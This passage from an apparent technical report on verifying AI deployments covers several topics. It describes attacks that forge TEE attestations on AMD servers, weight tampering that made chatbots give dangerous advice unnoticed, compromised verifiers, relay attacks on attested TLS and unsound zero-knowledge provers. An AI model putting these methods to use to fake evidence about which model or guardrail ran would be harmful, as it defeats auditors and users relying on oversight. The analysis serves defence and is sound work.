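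Cryptographic integrity prevents tampering between machines with different keys, so it protects a hospital that rents a virtual machine from a dishonest host. It does not help the user in the running example. A developer who wants to pretend that model M answered after guardrail G ran owns the rogue virtual machine, so the machine and its record use the same key.

DDRop also interferes with confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, but the team reports forged attestations only for TDX. An older physical attack had already forged AMD attestations. Wilke's doctoral dissertation describes how it made two addresses refer to the same physical memory, which got around SEV-SNP's ban on writing to protected pages. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that the current generation of memory makes such attacks impractical, so they dropped writes instead. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*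 puts an attack of the older type outside the company's threat model, as AMD did with TEE.fail. AMD could not exclude the three software attacks on the same grounds.

### How AMD protects the stored measurement

AMD's security processor stores each virtual machine's measurement and debugging setting on a page of ordinary memory. It encrypts the page, but nothing checks whether somebody has altered the ciphertext. The encryption is also deterministic, so an attacker can place a harmless virtual machine's page at some address, copy the 48 encrypted bytes of its measurement, and later write them into a malicious machine's page at the same address. The copied bytes still decrypt to the harmless machine's measurement.

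The Reverse Map Table (RMP) normally prevents this by listing the owner of every page and who may write to it. The RMP is in ordinary memory as well, and some of its entries protect the table itself. The security processor fills in the table when SEV-SNP starts. A measurement is therefore reliable only if nobody can write to the page that holds it. That requires a correct RMP, and the RMP is correct only if the security processor's writes reached memory.

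Those writes travel over Infinity Fabric, the network that links the parts of an AMD chip. The start-up firmware, known as UEFI or BIOS, sets part of the network's routing. The motherboard's maker supplies this firmware, and AMD's threat model treats it as untrusted.

### Three ways to misdirect the security processor

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, altered the start-up firmware so that it never locked the routing settings. They could then redirect the security processor's writes to an address that no device used. Start-up finished without an error, but the writes were lost and the RMP still contained whatever the hypervisor had put there. The security processor had checked that the RMP was in ordinary memory and did not overlap with any device, but it never checked that the firmware had locked the routing, so the attacker could change the settings those checks relied on.

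The attack in *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) needs no altered firmware. The researchers found that the security processor could write to certain control registers that the hypervisor could not. The hypervisor is allowed to ask the security processor to copy data into the memory of a virtual machine that has debugging switched on, so they created such a machine and moved the control registers to the same address as its memory. The security processor approved the request as an ordinary memory write, and the chip delivered the data to the registers with the highest privilege. This is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker tricks a privileged component into misusing its authority. The researchers used it to turn off the RMP checks on external devices, then had a graphics card overwrite the stored measurement.

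Mior also redirects the writes that set up the RMP, but to a graphics card the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers chose a card because they believe the security processor reads the values back to check them. The card could return the right values, so the check passed while part of the real table stayed uninitialized. The attack also worked with AMD's option to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor turned on.

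All three attacks achieved both a false measurement and unauthorized debugging:

| | Fabricked | BreakFAST | Mior |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Hypervisor and a device such as a graphics card | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and a device |
| Generations tested | Zen 5 | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Zen 5 |
| Switching on debugging | 1.97 attempts on average over 1,006 experiments | Succeeded in all 100,000 trials, with 2.04 attempts on average | Succeeded in all 1,000 trials |
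| False measurement | 100% success | 100% success, in about a millisecond | Succeeded |
| AMD's response | Acknowledged the flaw and planned a public identifier for it; later issued a fix | Acknowledged the flaw and issued two public identifiers | Firmware for the security processor dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware for server makers planned for December |

The Fabricked and Mior teams each tested one processor model and lacked suitable equipment to change the firmware on older generations. The Mior team considers Zen 3 (the Milan generation) and Zen 4 potentially affected. *RMPocalypse* (2025), an earlier attack on the same start-up process, affected all three generations.

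### When an untrusted component belongs to the trusted computing base

AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP lists the hardware, its microcode, the security processor's firmware and the virtual machine's own image as trusted. Everything else, including the start-up firmware and the hypervisor, may be hostile. But Fabricked showed that, because the trusted components lacked one check, malicious start-up firmware could make an attested claim false without the user noticing. On the affected machines, that firmware was therefore part of the trusted computing base. A vendor's list records what its engineers intended to exclude, but whether they succeeded depends on every check in the trusted components.

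Nothing in SEV-SNP verifies the start-up firmware, because the design was supposed to make its contents irrelevant, so the verifier could not have compensated. A component that is in the trusted computing base by accident is worse in this respect than an intended one, which designers usually arrange for verifiers to check. Rezabek and colleagues' proof-of-location scheme measures the host's software, but it doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP.

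Some motherboards accept only firmware that their maker has signed. This would hinder a developer who bought such a server, but Schlüter and colleagues point out that large cloud companies often have custom motherboards and can install any firmware they like.

AMD's patches are meant to put the start-up firmware back outside the trusted computing base. The Fabricked patch blocked one method of attack, and Mior then found another. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found yet another. They had the hypervisor configure a hardware bridge so that the security processor and the main processor no longer read the same contents from memory. Between RMPocalypse and Mior, researchers published five attacks on SEV-SNP in a little over a year, several of them by overlapping teams. This suggests that the design is hard to secure by adding one check at a time. Giersfeld and colleagues make a similar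 argument and recommend that the security processor use its highest privilege only when a task requires it, although this may need new hardware.

Nobody has published an equivalent software attack on Intel's start-up process, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the process were well documented. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's processors but gave up because the checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD partly because it had published source code. Google's security researchers reviewed how TDX handles malicious start-up firmware and found no weakness, but they complained about the same lack of documentation.

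### How this differs from a stolen key

A developer with a stolen attestation key can forge reports on a laptop, but in these attacks the attacker must control a real server each time they produce a report. DDRop boards for a thousand servers would cost $159,000, at $159 each, and somebody would have to install them. The software attacks scale better because a cloud company can send the same altered software to every machine it runs.

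A register of chips would reveal heavy reuse of one stolen key, but it would show nothing unusual here because each chip is where it should be and signs for only one machine. Accepting only processors listed as being in guarded buildings would still exclude a developer with a server at home, but not the company that runs the building.

Revoking a chip's certificate also does little, because the attacker never had the key and can repeat the attack on any other chip with the same flaw. A patch can help more here than after a key theft. AMD's versioned keys let a verifier require the repaired firmware, and an unpatched machine cannot sign as if it were patched, unless it is a Milan machine whose root seed somebody has extracted. Once updated, a server that previously gave false reports can give true ones, because its attestation key never leaked. The owner of a virtual machine that a host may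 have put into debugging mode should still replace any passwords and keys it contained.

DDRop is harder to fix because a software update might block a particular use of it but cannot add freshness to the memory encryption of existing chips.

Patches also take time. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* dates the public disclosure to April 2026. The researchers note that cloud companies have to learn about a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the patch, even though the cloud company is the attacker that confidential computing is meant to stop.

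A trusted timestamp helps an auditor reading old records less when the chip had a design flaw than when someone stole a key. A flawed chip could have signed a false measurement on any date before the repair, and the timestamp would still be correct. The auditor needs to know whether the machine was running repaired firmware when it signed. A flaw that researchers discover next year will also cast doubt on reports that look sound today.

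### Models altered after the measurement

A measurement can also be accurate when the chip records it but become misleading later. In the debugging attacks, an unmodified virtual machine starts and passes attestation, and the host then gains the ability to read and rewrite its memory.

The weights are the obvious part of an AI model to rewrite. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reported for CNN on research by the security company Eclypsium. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two demonstrations. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking care. Eclypsium said such an attack can take less than a minute and that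 users would not notice.

Eclypsium sells products that protect this kind of infrastructure, so it has an interest in the finding. However, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), NVIDIA took part in the demonstration, and 何 reports that two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the results. Geller writes in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Eclypsium thinks a subtle change could lead a model to write insecure code, such as code that checks certificates less strictly.

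A launch-time hash would catch some versions of this attack. If the measured program compares the hash of the weights file on disk with the expected hash before loading it, the program will refuse to load a file in which the intruder has changed even one byte. If the intruder replaces the graphics driver inside the virtual machine before the machine starts, the measurement will change, as long as it includes the driver. A later section describes a product whose measurements omitted important inputs.

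The hash cannot detect a change to the copy in memory. Suppose the server loads the correct weights at 9:00 and the intruder alters them in GPU memory at 10:00. A user who requests attestation at 10:01 gets a fresh report with the correct measurement, because the file, the program and the launch were all as described, but the altered model answers the user's question.

Protection after launch depends on the TEE keeping intruders out of memory. 何 reports NVIDIA's reply to the study, that strong controls on memory access effectively block these attacks, but not whether the machines in the demonstrations had a TEE switched on. If they did, the study would be a new break of the TEE and a more serious result. Otherwise, it mainly shows why a developer should use one.

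The measured program could also hash the weights in memory at regular intervals. A check every ten minutes has a 10% chance of catching a change that lasts one minute, and no chance if the intruder knows the schedule and avoids it. An intruder with full access to the virtual machine's memory could also disable the check. A zero-knowledge proof of each answer protects better against this attack, because the altered weights no longer match the public commitment.

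### Success rates and real attacks

The 100% success rates apply only when the attacker already controls a vulnerable machine. Giersfeld and colleagues' 100,000 trials show that BreakFAST is very reliable on the machines they used, but show little about other motherboards and firmware, and nothing about how many people have tried it. The Fabricked team avoided testing on rented cloud servers because a mistake could have ruined the machine, so it is unknown how well their attack would work against the firmware big cloud companies run.

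These experiments give the chance, for the union bound, of a false measurement once the attacker has the necessary access. A developer who owns an unpatched server with a permissive motherboard almost certainly has that access, so P(H) is close to one if the developer wants to lie. For a customer of a large cloud company, P(H) depends mostly on whether the company or a rogue employee would attempt the attack, which laboratory experiments cannot measure.

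The absence of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has used these attacks. The attacker can restore the original memory afterwards, and Giersfeld and colleagues expect the attack to leave no trace except small timing anomalies that also occur in normal operation. If each attack had a 1% chance of discovery, the chance that a hundred independent attacks would all go unnoticed would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

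## The verifier: what its compromise falsifies and what can be checked again

An attacker who takes over the verifier host can issue a signed "pass" for anything, without copying an attestation key or making a chip sign a false measurement. Designers of attestation systems mostly assume this won't happen. For example, *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses one central verifier to monitor AI agents on a supercomputer, and its threat model excludes attackers who compromise the verifier or its signing keys.

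### What the checking side trusts

A verifier has a trusted computing base of its own, with at least six parts that can make a result false:

- The parser reads evidence that an attacker may have written, and a bug in it can give the attacker control of the whole program.
- The certificate library follows the chain up to the vendor's root key. If it skips a step, a home-made certificate passes.
- The reference values are the approved hashes. An intruder who adds the hash of a program without guardrail G can get a genuine report from that program accepted.
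- The policy turns the checks into a verdict. Deleting the rule that debugging must be off takes one line.
- The clock decides which certificates have expired. If it runs a year slow, old revocation lists look current.
- The result-signing key produces the attestation result, and a copy of it works on any computer.

Parsers and certificate libraries are especially exposed because they process bytes that the attacker chose. A verifier also needs many parsers. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that every TEE has its own evidence format and that cloud companies add their own wrappers. Trustee, a widely used open-source verifier, treats Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as four platforms because Microsoft's Azure packages the evidence from each in its own way. Its 11 checking modules all run inside the verifier's own process with full privileges, so a bug in the module for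 a rarely used chip can falsify results for every other chip. Some modules rely on OpenSSL, whose certificate parser once had a flaw that let attackers run code remotely.

Veraison, another open-source verifier, runs its modules as separate processes, which confines the effects of some bugs but not all. *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists several security advisories against Veraison, including one with a severity of at least 9 out of 10.

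### TrustMee's two trusted computing bases

TrustMee moves the risky code into a sandbox. The server being checked supplies its evidence along with a component (a small program that checks that kind of evidence) or the component's name. The verifier runs the component in WebAssembly, a format that web browsers use to run untrusted code. The component can't access the result-signing key or other components' files, its computing time is limited, and it gets network access only if someone the verifier's operator trusts has signed it.

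The developer being checked supplies the checking component, so a dishonest developer could send one that always answers "pass". To guard against this, the verifier hashes the component before running it and puts the hash and the signer's public key into the result. The policy can then accept only components signed by Intel, for example. The verifier must also choose the policy without using the component's output. Otherwise a malicious component could falsely claim to have checked an Intel report, and the verifier would apply Intel's rules to measurements the component had invented.

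Sadri Sinaki and colleagues divide the verifier's trusted computing base (TCB) in two. The host-security TCB is the code that could take over the verifier, namely the host program, the WebAssembly runtime and its compiler. The result-correctness TCB is the code that could make a particular verdict wrong. For evidence from an Intel chip, it includes Intel's component but not AMD's. A faulty component can misjudge its own platform, but it can't steal the signing key or falsify results for other platforms.

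They built components for five kinds of evidence and compared the speed of three with the equivalent modules in Trustee:

| Evidence | What the component checks | Time compared with Trustee's module |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Signature, AMD's certificates and configuration | 3.67 times as long; 1.47 times if the host does the cryptography |
| Intel TDX | Signature, Intel's certificates and measurements | 3.3% faster |
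| Intel SGX | The same, for Intel's older TEE | 6.7% faster |
| Kata agent policy | Which software and commands the host may ask a confidential virtual machine to run | No equivalent |
| ReCFA | Whether a running program followed its permitted paths | No equivalent |

The Intel results reflect both sandboxing and the team's replacement of Intel's checking library with a faster one. When both sides used the new library, the sandboxed versions were about three times slower. But the delays are small. With the host doing the cryptography, the AMD check takes less than 3 milliseconds longer than Trustee's. Compiling a component that the verifier has never seen before adds a one-time delay of a quarter to half a second.

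TrustMee's security evaluation is based on its design and includes no attempt to break out of the sandbox. It explicitly assumes that the adversary does not control the verifier host. The runtime and compiler must also be sound. The compiler has had two published bugs that could have let code escape on ordinary server processors, though researchers have since formally verified some of its rules. The policy, reference values and result-signing key must still be trusted, as must whoever decides which signers to accept. TrustMee therefore makes it harder to take over a verifier by sending it malformed evidence, but it does not protect against someone who logs in with a stolen administrator password.

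### Who should run the verifier

The damage from a compromised verifier also depends on how many people rely on it:

| Who checks the evidence | Who is deceived if the checking machine is compromised | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user, on their own device | One user | Few users have the software or a reason to trust the reference values |
| An independent service | Every customer of the service | One key and one host are worth a lot to an attacker |
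| The chip vendor's service | Every customer of the service | The vendor certifies the chip and also judges it |
| The developer's own service | Everyone who relies on the developer | The developer is judging its own claim |

Checking raw evidence takes little computing power; as an earlier section noted, a user can verify a guardrail attestation in about 5 milliseconds. But the user still depends on the vendor's online data. To check a TDX report, for example, the software needs Intel's certificates, revocation lists and information about which firmware versions are current. Someone who blocks or delays that data may be able to make old firmware look acceptable, so the software should reject evidence when the data is missing or stale.

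Intel and NVIDIA run verification services, Intel Trust Authority and the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. The security company CENSUS used both in *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, its evaluation of a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have verification services for their own clouds, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues describe these services as tightly tied to those platforms.

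Using the vendor's verification service is reasonable in one respect, since Intel already holds the root key and, if dishonest, could deceive the user whoever did the checking. But the service adds a new way to fail even if the vendor is honest, because an attacker could break into it. A vendor can keep its root key offline and use it rarely, while a verification service needs its signing key available all day on machines that answer requests from strangers. If a user needs a "pass" from Intel for the processor and another from NVIDIA for the GPU, and each service has a 0.5% chance of compromise, the chance that at least one verdict is unreliable is about 1%.

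A developer's own verification service gives no protection against that developer, however good its software. It can still help one team inside the company check that another deployed the right model. A regulator should run its own verifier or choose one with no stake in the result, and should keep the raw evidence in either case.

### A verifier host compromised from day 10 to day 20

Suppose an independent service checks 500 reports a day, and an intruder controls its host from the start of day 10 to the start of day 20. The service issues 5,000 results in that time. All of them are void, including the correct ones, because nobody can tell which results the intruder changed. The "fail" results are void as well as the "pass" results, since the intruder might have wanted to shut out an honest server.

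The underlying claim may still be true even if the verifier's result is void. The chips signed their reports independently of the verifier, so if somebody kept the reports, an uncompromised verifier elsewhere can check them again. Checking all 5,000 would take 25 seconds at 5 milliseconds each.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a record that would allow a check to be repeated. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals, but keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Each evaluation leaves a signed, timestamped bundle that links hashes of the proposal, a measurement of the model and rubric, and the output. An appeals board that doubts the original check can repeat it from the bundle. A successful recheck shows that the declared model scored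 the proposal that arrived, but not that the score was fair.

Rechecking requires the report and its certificates, along with the revocation data and reference values that applied at the time. A relying party that forwarded the raw evidence to the verifier could have kept a copy, but one that received only the verifier's result has to ask the server's operator, who may be the party under suspicion. If the only copy was on the compromised host, the intruder may have deleted it or replaced it with a genuine report about another machine.

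If the verifier chose the nonces, the intruder could have reused one from an old report to make that report seem to answer a new request. On recheck, the signature would be valid and the nonce would match the verifier's records, even if the server had stopped running guardrail G weeks earlier. A recheck can confirm that a report was fresh only if the relying party generated the nonce or recorded it somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. Otherwise, it shows only that the machine was in the approved state at some point.

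Some consequences can't be undone. In Anthropic's design, described earlier, a keyserver releases the key to a model's weights after a successful check. If the intruder makes it approve the wrong machine on day 12, a recheck on day 21 will reveal the mistake, but the thief will already have the weights. The same is true of prompts users sent to a machine they believed was private. Changing the encryption key protects what the owner encrypts later, but not the copies already taken.

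Theft of the result-signing key would also cast doubt on results dated before the theft or after the cleanup. Suppose the intruder copied the key on day 10, the operator cleaned the host on day 20, and the relying parties stopped accepting the key on day 27. The intruder could still forge results for a week after the cleanup. As with a stolen attestation key, results dated before day 10 would be suspect unless an independent timestamp showed that they existed before the theft.

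A hardware security module is a device that signs on request and never exports its key. It would limit this damage, but it would still sign a result dated day 25 if the compromised host sent one. The operator should therefore replace the key even if nobody could have copied it. Relying parties can guard against results signed in advance by requiring each result to contain a nonce they have just chosen.

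### True evidence from the wrong machine

A user can be deceived even when the verifier works correctly, if the evidence describes a different machine from the one the user is talking to. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led a formal analysis of this problem in attested TLS. TLS encrypts web connections, and attested TLS adds evidence that the other end is inside a TEE.

The simplest attack is a relay attack. The user's software connects to the attacker's machine instead of the attested server and sends it a nonce. The attacker passes the nonce to the genuine server over a second connection, receives a report containing it, and forwards the report to the user. The certificates, measurement and nonce are all correct, so the user's software accepts the report and sends its prompt, encrypted so that the attacker can read it. Usama and Peg (2026) distinguish this from a diversion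 attack, in which the connection ends at another machine, perhaps in a different data centre. Diversion is possible because the evidence does not include the server's name.

To prevent relaying, something in the evidence must tie it to one connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, state the requirement as a condition on keys. For any piece of evidence, if the client accepts it on a connection with key x, and the server issued it on a connection with key y, then

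x = y

In a relay attack, the client shares x with the attacker, the attacker shares y with the server, and the two differ.

The team used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. Each used one or more of four inputs: two kinds of nonce, the server's public key and a value computed early in the connection. None of the seven tied the evidence to the key that encrypts the user's data. All of them send the evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys, before the client has authenticated the server.

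The difficulty of the attack depends on what the evidence contains. If it contains only a nonce, the attacker just has to forward messages. If it also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key, which is supposed to stay inside the TEE. This work led to an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, CVE-2026-33697, which is of the second kind and concerns Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI computing. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10 and lists the attack as requiring local access and being highly difficult.

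Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list the other affected systems and a timeline of responses. Their November draft gives the latest status:

| System | What tied the evidence to the connection | Response | Status in November 2026, according to Sardar's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | Nonce and server's public key | Maker acknowledged the flaw and published an advisory in March | Moved to attestation after the handshake |
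| Reference code of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Nonce and server's public key | Consortium archived the code in July | Archived |
| Privasys libraries | One of the handshake methods | Maker acknowledged the flaw in July | Moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Nonce and server's public key | Maker published an advisory in July and others later | Still vulnerable |
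| Meta's Private Processing, for WhatsApp | Nonce; later nonce and server's public key | None in the September timeline | Still vulnerable |

Cocos AI's own post, *TLS and TEEs*, accepts the finding and lists Meta, Edgeless and the consortium's code as also affected. According to Sardar (2026), the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively but had not used formal methods.

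Other engineers dispute how much the result matters. Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. That is correct, but it doesn't help users of the affected products. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that well-built versions include the server's certificate in the evidence, and that under its assumptions an attacker could get the private key only by physical attack. The security of the IETF's draft specification, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), also depends on the TEE protecting that key.

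That dependence is a weak point. On unpatched AMD servers, the debugging attacks in the previous section let a malicious host read a confidential virtual machine's memory, including the TLS key, without physical access. The host could read prompts the same way, but the stolen key would also let it deceive users from another machine. Sardar and colleagues add that a key may be guessable if the software generated it from poor random numbers. They cite a flaw that made AMD's Zen 5 processors sometimes return insufficiently random values while reporting success, although nobody has shown that it exposed a key in attested TLS.

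Sardar's team compares the 7.5 with scores of 5.9 or lower for attacks such as Fabricked and BreakFAST, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because it leaves out WireTap and TEE.fail, which undermine attestation more thoroughly than a relay does but have no score because the vendors placed physical attacks outside their threat models. By late November the team had also counted 20 catalogue entries related to attestation during the handshake, 14 of them critical. The 20 entries cover faults in parsing, key storage and access control as well as relaying.

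As a remedy, they recommend attesting after the handshake. The two ends then share a secret unique to their connection, and the evidence can include a value computed from it. An attacker in the middle has a different secret with each side, so the value in a relayed report would not match. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead ties the evidence to a new number the server generates for each connection, so a thief who has the server's long-term key can't use it to relay evidence. This requires the measured software to generate the number and keep the matching secret inside the virtual machine.

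A relay attack can defeat a claim about privacy without defeating a claim about which model answered. If the signed report contains a hash of the response, as in the guardrail scheme described earlier, an attacker relaying the traffic can still read the user's prompt but can't replace the response without causing a hash mismatch.

Rechecking stored evidence doesn't expose a relay, because the evidence is genuine and passes again. An auditor would also need a record of the client's connection to compare with what the report was bound to. If the report contained only a nonce, the auditor can't make this comparison.

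### Several verifiers, reproducible code and public logs

Requiring two of three verifiers to agree reduces the risk from any one compromised host, but as noted earlier, it protects less well against failures with a shared cause. Verifiers may use the same certificate library, take reference values from the same list and fetch revocation data from the same vendor, perhaps without their operators realising it. TrustMee would add another shared dependency. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues consider it wasteful for Trustee and Veraison to maintain separate code for AMD's reports, and would have every verifier run one shared component. That would save work, but a fault in the component would produce the same wrong verdict everywhere. A regulator who wants independent verdicts should pay for separate implementations.

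Multiple verifiers provide redundancy only if they also check the same thing. In an IETF proposal for multiple verifiers, each one appraises a different layer or device, and a lead verifier combines their results. This keeps each verifier simple, but an error in any one of them can make the combined result wrong.

If the verification code is open and always builds to the same bytes, outsiders can read the rules and confirm which version has a given hash. TrustMee's results include that hash, but the host writes it, so an intruder on the host can put the honest component's hash beside an invented verdict. Reproducible code is more useful for rechecking a verdict. If a second party runs the same component on the same evidence, reference values and date and gets a different answer, the first host probably had a fault or an intruder.

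Running the verifier inside a TEE lets it attest to its own code. This makes it harder to change the code unnoticed, but exposes the verifier to the hardware failures described in the previous two sections. If the user's own device checks the attestation, no further verifier is needed, but the user has to trust the device.

Public transparency logs already exist for software. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute to such a log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match an entry in it. In Project Oak, which is open source, a client-side library similarly checks the logged endorsement. An intruder who wanted approval for a modified program would have to publish its hash in the log, where researchers could ask what it was.

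A log of the verifier's results would help expose forgeries made with a stolen result-signing key. If relying parties accept only results that appear in the log, a thief has to publish each forgery there. The operator can compare the log with its own records every day and investigate any result that its host never issued. The log also fixes the order of entries, so in the earlier example a thief couldn't add a result on day 12 that appeared to date from day 3. Publishing only hashes would keep customers' details private.

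Someone other than the verifier has to keep the log. Li and colleagues' system writes every decision to a tamper-evident ledger, which would stop an intruder from editing old entries, but an intruder who controlled the verifier could still add false ones. The log's keeper could also show different people different versions unless outsiders compare what they receive.

A false result that the compromised host itself issued would match the host's records, so finding it requires the raw evidence. An auditor could pick 1% of logged results at random and ask for the evidence behind them. If the intruder issued 200 false results with no valid evidence, the chance that the sample misses all of them is

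0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

so the auditor has an 87% chance of catching at least one. With a single false result, the chance is only 1%.

The extra verifiers should therefore check the evidence before any irreversible decision, such as releasing the key to a model's weights. Each should run different code on a different host and send its own nonce to the server.

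## Software tests of zero-knowledge proofs: false claims that still verify

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the hardware attacks in earlier sections because they don't depend on a chip vendor. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give this as one reason to prefer them to TEEs. The other is that anyone can check a proof, usually within seconds.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds reasons that apply to AI companies with secret models. Attestation ties a provider to particular GPUs and excludes other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A signed receipt is only a statement by the company under suspicion. Outsiders can't rerun the model either, because they lack the weights, the hidden prompt and the random seed.

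However, programmers still have to write the equations and the software that checks them, and researchers who test such software keep finding false statements that it accepts.

### What stays in the trusted computing base

Many of the tests concern zkVMs, which prove that an ordinary compiled program ran correctly. A developer writes the program, often in Rust, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions. The zkVM executes the binary and records every step. This record and some extra intermediate values make up the witness. The prover shows that the witness satisfies a fixed set of equations, called constraints, that describe how a processor should behave. The verifier checks the proof against a verifying key that identifies the binary, the public inputs, and the output.

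Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security tools for these proofs, treat each stage as a separate trust assumption. The trusted computing base of a proof therefore includes:

| Component | How its failure lets a false claim pass |
|---|---|
| Constraints | They allow steps that a real processor would never take |
| Compiler | The binary behaves differently from the source code |
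| Proof system's code | The verifier omits a check that the mathematics requires |
| Verifying key | It identifies the wrong program, or somebody generated it incorrectly |
| Setup secret (in some systems) | Anyone who kept a copy can forge proofs |
| Verifier host | An intruder reports "pass" whatever the proof contains |

### Secrets left over from the setup

Some proof systems, including the popular Groth16, need a one-time setup that turns secret random numbers into public parameters. The people who run the setup must then destroy the secrets. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that anyone who keeps the secrets can forge proofs.

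A leaked setup secret is therefore much like a stolen attestation key. The thief can prove any false statement about the program, from any computer, without running the model. But the damage is harder to contain, because a forged proof is indistinguishable from an honest one, whereas a forged attestation identifies the chip whose key leaked, so the vendor can revoke that one certificate. To recover from a leaked setup secret, the developer has to run a new setup and persuade every verifier to reject the old verifying key, which is more like replacing a vendor's root key.

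To reduce the risk, developers ask several people to contribute randomness in turn. The setup is safe if at least one of them destroys their share. If each of ten participants independently has a 50% chance of keeping or leaking a share, the chance that all ten do is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. But if all ten used the same faulty software, it could leak every share at once. Proof systems based only on hash functions avoid the problem because they need no secret setup.

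A setup can also fail because developers leave it unfinished. Two blockchain applications, Foom and Veil, launched without the last step of their setup. Two parameters in the verifying key should have been independent random values, but both still held the same placeholder, so the verifier's equation did not test whether the prover had a valid witness. Well-meaning hackers emptied Foom of about $1.4 million before a thief could, while an attacker took Veil's entire balance, worth about $5,000. zkSecurity, which audits such systems, admits that its reviews often excluded deployment and could have missed the mistake.

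### Verifiers that leave out a check

Bugs in the verifier's code can have the same effect. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) describes one in the software of Dusk Network, a blockchain with a market value of about $60 million. The verifier took four values from the proof and used them in its final equation without checking them against the verifying key. A dishonest prover could choose values that made the equation hold for any false statement, including one that created new money.

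OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports a subtler mistake in six systems, including the zkVMs Jolt and Nexus. Many proofs depend on random challenges that the prover cannot predict. To avoid a live exchange with the verifier, programmers compute each challenge by hashing what the prover has committed to so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The transform is safe only if the hash includes the public claim.

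For example, suppose a verifier wants to confirm that a claimed output y equals a committed value b, and that an error term a is zero. It can test both at once with a random challenge r:

(y − b) + r × a = 0 (mod 101)

If either statement is false, at most one of the 101 possible challenges satisfies the equation. Suppose that a = 3, b = 20 and the hash leaves out y. The prover can compute the challenge first, say r = 7, and then claim that y = 100. The left side is 80 + 21 = 101, which is zero modulo 101, so the false output passes. Real systems use a far larger modulus, but that doesn't prevent this attack if the prover can choose y after computing the challenge.

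### Constraints that allow impossible steps

Missing constraints are hard to notice because an honest prover still gets right answers and valid proofs. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenVM, a zkVM. OpenVM split certain 12-bit numbers into two bytes, so 4,095 became 255 + 15 × 256. The second byte of a 12-bit number can't exceed 15, but no constraint enforced this. A dishonest prover could replace the 15 with 31, and the program would calculate with 8,191 instead of 4,095.

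To find such gaps, a tester has to try to prove false claims. *ARGUZZ* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents a tool that does this automatically. Arguzz generates two versions of a random calculation that should always agree, such as the remainder of a divided by b + c and the remainder of a divided by (c + 0) + b. It combines them into one program that outputs whether they match. After a normal run, Arguzz runs the program again with a prover altered to introduce an error, such as swapping one number for another, and gives the resulting proof to the unmodified verifier. If the program outputs a mismatch and the proof still passes, the constraints are too weak.

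Hochrainer and colleagues tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them: RISC Zero, Nexus and Jolt. Three of the bugs were soundness bugs, which let false statements pass. The other eight were completeness bugs, which stop an honest user from proving a true statement. The most serious bug let RISC Zero verify a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0, when the correct remainder is 2. The same bug affected every instruction that used three registers. RISC Zero was already in commercial use and had undergone security audits. Its developers paid a $50,000 reward and changed 43 files to fix the bug.

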